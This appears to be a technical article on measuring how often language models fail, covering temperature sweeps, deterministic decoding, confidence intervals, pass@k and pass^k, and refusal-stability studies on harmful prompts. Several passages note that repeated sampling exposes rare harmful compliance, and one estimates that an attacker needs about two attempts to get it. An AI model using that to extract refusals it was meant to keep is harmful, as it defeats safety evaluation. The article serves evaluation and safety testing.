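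Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put it at 34% for SGLang. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested two larger models on four GPUs and found that each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long with SGLang's deterministic mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long with vLLM's. Their own method, which keeps the fast kernels but prevents the batch from influencing which one runs, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output reduced the speed of the whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this kind of slowdown may be why people use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification.

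Hosted services offer less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a best effort to repeat an answer, and users in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the company is phasing the seed out. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers often vary even with the same seed and server configuration. Anthropic's 2025 documentation warned that temperature zero was not fully deterministic. Moonshot AI doesn't let users change the temperature of Kimi K2.6. Evaluators who need exact repeats will usually have to run an open model themselves.

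### What a changing or repeatable answer shows

If a greedy answer changes between runs, the evaluator should first check that the prompt stayed the same. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changes if a test runs past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this change could look like a hardware effect, with a difference of up to 37.6% in how often outputs diverged between GPUs.

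If the prompt was identical, two tokens were probably almost tied at some point, but choosing one over the other may not change the model's behaviour. Both versions of the Feynman answer, for example, give a correct birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City. The final answer can also stay the same when the wording changes. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed the greedy answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. In other cases the behaviour changes, for instance from refusal to compliance.

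Even then, repeated greedy runs don't measure the behaviour probability. In the earlier example, "Sure" was the likeliest first token although 60% of sampled answers were refusals. If "Sorry" were almost tied with "Sure", the greedy answer might comply in half the runs or in nearly all of them, depending on the load, while the refusal rate under sampling stayed at about 60%.

A repeatable answer can still be rare. Suppose the model recommends the harmful dose in only 5% of its answers to the painkiller prompt. If an evaluator samples in a deterministic mode and one seed produces that dose, the same seed will produce it every time. This makes the failure easier to study, but 100 runs with that seed count as only one sample when estimating how often the failure occurs.

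## What does a temperature sweep show?

A temperature sweep measures the same behaviour at several temperatures while the model and the prompt stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, so evaluators tend to treat a failure that becomes more frequent as the temperature falls as the model's usual behaviour, and one that becomes less frequent as a rare draw. This interpretation is correct when a single choice between two tokens decides the outcome, but it can be wrong for most answers, which depend on many choices among many tokens.

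### When one choice between two tokens decides

Suppose the next token must be one of two. One has score a and leads to the failure, and the other has score b and leads to a good answer. Softmax gives the failure a probability p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so its odds, p / (1 − p), are eᵃ⁻ᵇ. The logarithm of the odds is simply a − b. Temperature divides both scores by T, so:

log-odds at temperature T = (a − b) / T = (log-odds at temperature 1) / T

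Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A failure with a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and at T = 2 they become 3 to 1.

| Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

A modal failure therefore grows as the temperature falls, and a tail failure shrinks. No change of temperature takes either one across 50%.

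The formula also lets an evaluator check whether this simple case applies. If it does, a failure that occurs in 25% of answers at T = 2 should occur in 10% at T = 1 and about 1% at T = 0.5. If the measured rates differ from these by more than sampling noise can explain, something other than a single two-way choice is affecting them.

### How cooling can favour a minority behaviour

Changing the temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, for a single choice of token, raising the temperature always spreads the probability more evenly. But a behaviour often includes several tokens, and its total probability can rise or fall.

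In the earlier example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.40 and leads to compliance, while "Sorry" at 0.35 and "Unfortunately" at 0.25 lead to refusal. The model complies 37% of the time at T = 2, 40% at T = 1, 46% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 0.2. With greedy decoding it always complies. An evaluator seeing this rise would probably call compliance the modal behaviour, although the model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1. Compliance rises because lowering the temperature favours the most likely token, and the probability of refusal is split between two tokens. At very high temperatures the three tokens become almost equally likely, so the refusal rate approaches two-thirds.

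The check above would detect this. If a single two-way choice decided the outcome, 40% compliance at T = 1 would imply 31% at T = 0.5 and 45% at T = 2, so lowering the temperature would reduce compliance instead of raising it.

A failure can also be most common at an intermediate temperature. Suppose the right token has a probability of 40%, a wrong one has 30%, and 30 nonsensical tokens have 1% each. The wrong token's probability is 13% at T = 2, 30% at T = 1, 36% at T = 0.5 and 19% at T = 0.2, and greedy decoding never picks it. An evaluator who tested only T = 1 and greedy decoding would conclude that lowering the temperature removes the error, but a user at T = 0.5 would see it more often than at T = 1.

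### Cooling tokens is different from cooling answers

The software applies temperature to each token separately, without regard to what follows, an approach that *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls myopic. A low temperature therefore does not necessarily make the model's most probable whole answers more probable. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the opposite belief a common misconception.

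*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token answers, where each token is either a or b. The table compares ordinary sampling at T = 0.5 with a method that squares the probability of each complete answer and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | Whole answers squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 54% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
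| ab | 6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| ba | 20% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| bb | 20% | 15.4% | 10.7% |

Answers that start with b have a total probability of 40%. Token-by-token cooling reduces this to 31%, because it compares only 60% for a with 40% for b. Squaring whole answers reduces it to 21%, because the 40% consists of two answers that are each fairly unlikely. Karan and Du express the difference as a sum of powers against a power of sums. With α = 1/T, the weights of a possible next token are:

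whole answers: Σ p(answer)^α, over all answers that continue with this token

token by token: (Σ p(answer))^α, over the same answers

The difference also shows up in practice. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models to imitate the distribution over whole answers that sharpening produces. For one model that had already learned from automatically checked answers, this training raised the MATH500 score by 4.4 points, while lowering the temperature did not improve it.

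Lowering the temperature at each token can even make whole answers more varied. In an example from Mattei and Loureiro, a model makes two yes-or-no choices. It says yes to the first with a probability of 51%. After a yes, the second choice is almost a coin toss, and after a no, one option has a probability of 99%. A lower temperature makes the first yes more likely, so the model reaches the coin toss more often. The entropy of the complete answers, a measure of their variety, rises slightly, from about 1.52 bits at T = 0.5 to 1.55 bits at T = 0.1.

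Sharpening whole answers wouldn't reliably reveal the modal behaviour either. In the painkiller example, the correct advice came in 1,000 wordings at 0.07% each, and the harmful dose in one sentence at 5%. Squaring these probabilities would make the harmful sentence about five times as common as all the correct wordings together. Neither method acts directly on the probabilities of behaviours, which are what the evaluator wants to compare.

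### Refusals at four temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran a temperature sweep on refusals, sending 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Each model answered each prompt five times per temperature with different random seeds, giving 70,080 answers. Larsen turned off top-p so that only the temperature changed the distribution. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

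Larsen counted a prompt as flipping if its answers didn't all receive the same label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped within the five runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
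| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

The mean flip rate more than doubled from T = 0 to T = 1, but the effect on a typical prompt was small. On average, the most common label made up 97.7% of a prompt's answers at T = 0 and 94.2% at T = 1. Kendall's W, which measures how consistently the prompts ranked the four temperatures by stability, was only 0.038 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order for every prompt). The effect was still statistically significant because there were so many prompts.

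A flip can occur even if the model's usual behaviour hasn't changed. If 5% of the answers to a prompt receive a different label from the rest, five runs will include a flip about 23% of the time. More runs make a flip more likely, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. When Larsen pooled all 20 runs per prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped.

The simple formula doesn't explain all these results. If the label depended on a single two-way choice, one with a probability of 20% at T = 1 would fall to about 1% at T = 0.3 and rarely appear in five runs. Yet Qwen 3's flip rate fell only from 18.4% to 17.6% between those temperatures. Perhaps most of the flipping prompts were close to evenly balanced between labels. Choices later in the answer, such as whether to add a warning, or an inconsistent judge could also have kept the labels changing.

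Raising the temperature did not make the models comply more, either. The share of fully compliant answers was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may have been too incoherent to count as help.

Changes on different prompts may also have cancelled out. Suppose a model complies 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, and a single two-way choice decides each case. Its average compliance is then 50% at every temperature, even though each prompt's rate moves towards 50% as the temperature rises. Mattei and Loureiro warn more generally that averages over many inputs can respond to temperature in unexpected ways. Evaluators should therefore plot each prompt's rate as well as the average.

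### How much came from the judge

Some flips came from the labels. Larsen also used Llama 3.1 70B to label the answers of two of the models, and it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Most disagreements were over answers that Llama labelled as refusals and Claude labelled as partial or full compliance. Counting only answers the judges agreed on cut the flip rate for these two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that 9.3-point drop may reflect real variation in the models' behavior, because a model that varies between refusing and complying produces borderline answers, which judges are likely to disagree about.

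Larsen measured judge noise more cleanly using answers whose text was identical. At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five runs for 643 prompts, and Claude, the judge, labelled the copies inconsistently for only one of them. For Qwen 2.5, Claude was inconsistent on 9 of 154 such prompts. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. The flip rates at T = 0 therefore combine judge noise with rounding differences on servers. Using greedy decoding for the judge, or giving all copies of the same text one label, would have removed some of the noise.

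The flip rate also depended on how answers were categorized. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the pooled rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he merged it with full compliance, the rate was 17.8%. Labels varied more where the rule was less clear. For 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, the most common label covered less than 80% of the answers, while this was true of none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

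An older test avoided judge noise by using a short program to check answers. In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models rules such as never to reveal a secret key, and the program checked each answer for the forbidden or required text. They ran the base version of Llama-2 7B 32 times on each of 1,695 test cases at several temperatures. At T = 0.9, it failed 266 cases every time and passed 224 every time. It passed some runs and failed others on the remaining 1,205 cases (71%), so a single run of each would have missed this variation. The average pass rate fell by 12.4% between T = 0 and T = 0.9, so greedy decoding overstated how well this model performed under sampling.

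### What 98.7% agreement means

Larsen's paper reports that a single run at T = 0 is 98.7% reliable, based on Llama 3.1 8B alone, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. This figure compares the label of one of five runs at T = 0 with the majority label of all five. It does not measure how often the greedy label matches what the model usually does at T = 1, so it does not show that one greedy answer is enough to judge a model. In the example with "Sure" at 0.40, all five greedy runs would comply, giving 100% agreement, although most sampled answers refuse.

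The other columns in Larsen's analysis also compare a few runs with the majority of the full set at the same temperature or, in the pooled case, with all 20 runs.

| Runs used | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 97.8% |

Larsen recommends one run with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling temperatures. The target is more than 97% agreement. At T = 0.7 and T = 1, meeting that target takes all five runs, which agree with themselves by definition, so the study doesn't show that five are enough at those temperatures.

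These numbers also concern only the majority label. If a model refuses four times and complies once, any three of those runs will have a majority of refusals, and an evaluator who records only the majority label will miss the failure. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 pairs of model and prompt. For half of those 454 pairs, he estimated that an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average to get one.

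Pooling runs across temperatures also combines different distributions, so a majority over all 20 runs describes a mixture that no user samples from. To estimate how often users encounter a failure, the evaluator needs repeated runs at the setting they use. The rest of the sweep shows how much that rate depends on the setting.

### Incoherent text and top-p

At high temperatures, a model may fail because it sampled a stray token, even if its answers at lower temperatures show that it can do the task. To find where this happens, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, took 100 mathematics answers that Llama 3.1 8B had got right with greedy decoding and looked at the points where its top token was a whole number. At each point, they compared finishing the answer greedily with sampling one token and then continuing greedily.

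In one problem about sports equipment, the greedy token priced some football boots at 20 dollars, which led to the correct total of 115. Sampling 30 instead led to a total of 105. A few positions like this carried a high risk of error, while many others could vary without harm. Removing unlikely tokens before sampling reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell as the temperature rose. An increase in errors at higher temperatures may therefore come from a few bad samples at sensitive positions, so it is weak evidence that the model's distribution favors a wrong answer.

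When a judge classifies refusals or other behaviours, incoherent text needs its own label. Larsen's scheme had none, so the judge had to put such answers in one of three other categories. Suppose that at T = 1, 10 of 100 answers comply and all 100 are coherent. At T = 1.5, 8 comply, 52 refuse and 40 make no sense. The compliance rate has fallen from 10% to 8% of all answers, but it has risen from 10% to 13% of coherent answers. If the judge counts nonsense as refusal, the model will appear to become safer as the temperature rises.

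Evaluators can look for incoherent text using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Troshin and colleagues computed it with a separate model. Text that is merely unusual may also score high, so someone should read a sample of the high-scoring answers.

Top-p can distort a sweep too, because the set of tokens it keeps depends on the temperature. Suppose the software applies temperature first and then top-p at 0.95, and three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1, the first two add up to only 90%, so top-p keeps all three. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The first two now exceed 95%, so top-p removes the third. If the model fails exactly when it picks that third token, its failure rate drops from 10% to zero, whereas temperature alone would have left it at about 2%. Top-p can matter more than temperature for whether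 a tail failure appears, so an evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of temperature should set top-p to 1.

### Which hosted models still accept a temperature?

Many of the newest hosted models, including Claude Fable 5.2, no longer allow a sweep. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that non-default values can also cause errors with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, but its text may lack Anthropic's watermark if the temperature is not the default, according to a note from November 2026.

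Whether an OpenAI model accepts a temperature setting can depend on whether it reasons before it answers. According to a user in the developer forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, more of the reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p when the request sets reasoning effort to "none". If the request doesn't mention reasoning, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 doesn't, because its default reasoning setting is different. EvoLink, a reseller of model access, lists no "none" option for GPT-6 Astra and notes that support for temperature varies across models. If the temperature can be set only when reasoning effort is "none", the sweep tests the model without reasoning, and the results may not match the behavior of the model people use.

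Some services accept a temperature and then ignore it, without returning an error that would alert the evaluator. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, does this for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Google does the same for some Gemini models. A sweep would then give roughly the same failure rate at every setting, and the evaluator might conclude that the failure doesn't depend on temperature.

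To check for this, the evaluator can request a short story 20 times at temperature 0.1 and 20 times at the default. If the openings vary just as much at 0.1, the service is probably ignoring the setting, and the evaluator will need a different model for the sweep, usually an open one.

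## How many samples does it take to call a failure consistent, intermittent or absent?

One failure and one success on the same prompt are enough to show that a failure is intermittent, provided the judge labelled both correctly. No number of runs can prove that a failure never or always happens. More runs only narrow the range of probabilities that fit the results. The true failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 runs without a failure, and as high as about 1% after 300.

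### Runs as coin tosses

Repeated runs of one prompt are like tosses of a coin whose bias nobody knows. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly f failures in n runs is:

P(f failures) = C(n, f) × pᶠ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶠ

Here C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f runs out of n. The evaluator knows f and n and wants to find p. The exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, keeps every value of p under which the result would not be too surprising. Suppose 3 of 10 runs fail. A true rate of 6.7% would produce three or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of 65% would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%, so the failure could be fairly uncommon or what the model usually does. With 30 failures in 100 runs, the interval is 21% to 40%, and with 300 in 1,000 it is 27% to 33%.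 Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

If none of n runs fails, the evaluator needs only an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, the rate at which n runs would produce no failures 5% of the time. When every run fails, the same calculation gives a lower limit.

| Runs | If none fail, the true failure rate is at most | If all fail, the true failure rate is at least |
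|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

These are one-sided 95% limits. An evaluator who calls an error consistent only if it occurs in at least 95% of answers needs 59 failures in a row to support that label. Measuring failures much rarer than 1% requires other methods, because plain sampling would take too many samples.

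Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. If none or all of the runs fail, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain even after two or three runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. For 3 failures in 10 runs, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%, which is too wide for a diagnosis.

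As the painkiller example showed, a short test often misses a rare failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern in 100 samples per prompt from a small Gemma model. The estimated failure probability was near zero for the first few and stabilized only after a moderate number of samples.

Evaluators should also choose the number of runs in advance. If they stop at the first failure and estimate the rate as one divided by the number of runs, their estimate for a failure with a true rate of 5% will average about 16%.

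The coin-toss formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. This may not hold if the runs share a random seed, the service returns a stored answer, or the provider updates the model partway through. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that runs of an AI agent can share hidden conditions, such as the state of a cache. Suppose an agent always succeeds in one cache state and always fails in another, and each state occurs half the time. Its average success rate is 50%, but four runs in quick succession will tend to share a state, so all four will succeed about half the time, compared with 6% for independent runs. Spreading the runs over several days and comparing the results by day can reveal the problem.

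### Why an average rate can't settle the question

An average failure rate is ambiguous, like the 70% score discussed earlier. Across 1,000 prompts, a 5% rate could mean that 50 prompts always fail or that every prompt fails 5% of the time. If the evaluator runs each prompt four times, 50 prompts (5%) fail at least once in the first case and about 185 (18.5%) in the second, since 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185.

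Two runs per prompt can be enough to tell consistent failures from intermittent ones. If 50 of 1,000 prompts always fail and the rest never do, 50 prompts fail twice and none fails just once. If every prompt instead fails 5% of the time, about 95 fail once and only two or three fail twice.

Real models fall between the extremes, and the measured rates exaggerate the differences between prompts. If all 1,000 prompts have a true failure rate of 5% and the evaluator runs each 20 times, about 358 prompts will show no failures and about 75 will show three or more. Someone who ranked them by measured rate would pick out 75 apparently troublesome prompts that are no worse than the rest. To estimate how much the prompts really differ, the evaluator can subtract the expected sampling noise. With p̂ as a prompt's measured rate over n runs:

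variance between prompts ≈ variance of p̂ across prompts − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

In the example with identical prompts, the two terms on the right are equal on average, so the estimate is close to zero.

### Clustering errors by prompt

Estimating how often a model fails on prompts in general requires many different prompts, and a common mistake is to count repeated runs of the same prompt as independent evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 20 times each, and five fail every time while the other 95 never fail. The extra runs only repeated the first result for each prompt, so the evaluator has seen 5 bad prompts in 100, which gives a 95% interval of 2% to 11%. Treating the results as 100 failures in 2,000 independent trials gives a misleadingly narrow interval of 4% to 6%.

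With m prompts and n runs of each, the variance of the average rate is:

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / n) / m

Running each prompt more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation within prompts, while adding prompts also reduces the uncertainty from differences between them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates this with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Pooling all 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3 points. The pooled figure is too low for generalizing to similar tasks. It is too high if the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, because differences between tasks then add no uncertainty and the correct figure is 2.0 points.

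The same problem arises when different prompts share material. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

Miller also calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of an average score. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each prompt twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds. An evaluator who wants a precise average should therefore use most of the budget on new prompts, but diagnosing a particular prompt requires running it many times.

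Lowering the temperature is no substitute for repeated runs. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns each of these probabilities into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

To check whether a change to a model has reduced its failures, an evaluator should run both versions on the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt. Wang calculates how much this helps on HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions. For a model that scores about 50%, a difference between two overall scores from one run each must be at least about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question, lowers that threshold to between 2 and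 4 points.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs in a way that helps to separate consistent from intermittent errors. If a prompt succeeds with probability s on each run, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds

pass^k = sᵏ, the chance that all k runs succeed

Programmers use pass@k because a test can often pick out the one working program among several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for tasks an agent has to get right every time.

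In the example with a 5% failure rate, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 95% if 5% of prompts always fail. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, pass@4 is above 99.99% and pass^4 is 81.5%. A wide gap between the two therefore points to intermittent errors. The evaluator has to calculate each measure for every prompt and then average, because raising the overall success rate to the fourth power would give 81.5% in both cases.

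Since nobody knows s, evaluators estimate both measures from c successes in n runs:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

These formulas cover every possible group of k runs out of the n. Suppose five of six runs succeed and k is 4. There are 15 possible groups, and each contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only five groups leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one-third.

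Putting the measured rate straight into the definition would give (5/6)⁴, or 48%, for pass^4. This shortcut overestimates on average. If a prompt's true success rate is 5/6, its true pass^4 is 48%, but the shortcut averages 57% over many six-run tests. The formula based on groups is right on average, although any single estimate can be far off. With six runs and k = 4, it can only give 0, 1/15, 1/3 or 1.

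The group formula also gives zero whenever there are fewer than k successes. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran AI agents 20 times on each of a set of business tasks, reports the shortcut instead. For an agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, the group formula gives a pass^20 estimate of zero, while the shortcut gives 36%.

Milletarì and Kundu used the same business tasks to compare a Qwen model before and after further training. On 104 banking tasks, the model's average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. The measured rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, but only 46 of these 97 changes were large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. Over all 507 tasks, pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly, while estimated pass^k rose. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

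### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test how reliably current models answer easy questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had answered its original question correctly.

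They ran 18 models six times on each prompt, without tools and with each provider's default decoding settings. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers at temperature zero. The strictest score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model would succeed on all 16 runs if it ran each of a family's four prompts four times. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 estimates, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 runs on a family right scores only one-third for that family.

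The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single run, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on a single run became large over 16 runs. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of the 29.4-point gap, because the exam counts a refusal as a failure.

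Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it failed in only some runs. The split varied between models and with how much they reasoned before answering. The table gives the results for three models, in percent.

| Model and reasoning effort | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
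|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9 | 97.9 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9 | 95.6 | 84.4 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 79.3 | 86.4 | 71.4 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest | 91.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The chance that a prompt fails consistently, meaning in all four runs, is 100% minus pass@4. The chance that it fails intermittently, meaning in some runs but not all, is pass@4 minus pass^4. For GPT-6.2 Astra, more reasoning cut the intermittent rate from 7.2% to 0.4% but left the consistent rate at 2.1%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, both rates fell by more than half.

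The figures for single prompts show that, with extra reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 became able to solve some prompts that it had almost always failed. Kelly and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning mainly makes models more consistent, because family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 runs succeeds, was close to 100% at either level of effort. But that measure can hide a consistent failure, since a model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth still scores 100%.

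The benefit of higher effort also depended on the task. For Gemini 4 Carbon, going from low to high effort raised family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Overall, Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both effort levels.

### Failures that depend on the exact prompt

If a model lacked the skill that a family tests, it should fail several of the family's prompts. But in most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on just one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 was 93.8%, so its family pass^4 would be about 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. The measured figure was 80.5%. For the top 12 models, the measured family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the figure for unrelated failures.

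However, different models tended to fail on the same variant. In families where at least three models failed, the worst variant accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures.

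Sampling noise can't explain this pattern, because random errors in separate models wouldn't tend to fall on the same prompt. Something about the prompt must cause many of the failures, such as a detail that models misread or a variant that is harder than it looks. The human volunteers answered only the original questions, so their results can't show whether a particular variant is equally easy. The answer key could also be wrong, although the spatial family had passed a manual check. When a second model reviewed the answers marked wrong across the whole exam, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

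### How firm is the half-and-half split?

Six runs are too few to sort individual prompts reliably. A prompt that a model fails six times out of six could still have a true success rate of up to 39%. If the true rate is 20%, the model will fail all six runs 26% of the time, and an intermittent error will then count as consistent. Conversely, a prompt that the model fails 95% of the time will produce at least one success in six runs 26% of the time, and will then count as intermittent although nearly all its answers are wrong.

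The results for all prompts together are more informative. If most of the prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra failed six times had a success rate of 20%, there should be almost three times as many similar prompts with at least one success. At its highest effort, the model gave very few mixed results, so most of its repeated failures are probably consistent errors. For models with many mixed results, it is harder to tell how many repeated failures are consistent and how many are intermittent. An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by running each prompt with six failures another 20 times. If all 20 runs failed, they would put an upper bound of 14% on the prompt's success rate without relying on the six runs used to select it.

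The choice of prompts may also have affected the split. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions. This filter also favours consistent errors. With a single model and four runs, a prompt the model always fails is certain to be kept, while one it fails 5% of the time has an 18.5% chance.

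Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so an unlucky run during selection can't have directly lowered those models' scores. But the newer models may share weaknesses with the older ones used to filter the prompts, and the balance between consistent and intermittent errors could be quite different on questions not chosen for difficulty.

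## Can a clean greedy answer hide a failure in the tail?

A clean greedy answer can hide a failure that appears in only a small share of sampled answers. If 2% of a model's sampled answers to a prompt fail, the greedy answer may well be clean, yet 128 draws will contain the failure at least once about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92. Researchers have compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling mainly on facts a model should have forgotten and harmful requests it should refuse. Sampling exposed many failures that did not appear in the greedy answers. However, the more answers an evaluator draws, the more lucky guesses and labelling errors the failure count will include.

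### Facts that resurface after unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to forget chosen facts, such as private details or copyrighted text. Evaluators usually check this by asking about those facts and reading the greedy answers. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed instead sampling many answers to each question, counting the leaks, and using the exact binomial method to put an upper limit on the leak probability. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Judging by its greedy answers, the model seemed to have forgotten them, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit was above 10%.

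Such a limit depends on the number of draws, so a high one can mean only that the evaluator drew too few answers. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers in their tests of single questions. With that many, a 95% limit is 0.3% if no answers leak, and it exceeds 10% only if more than 80 do.

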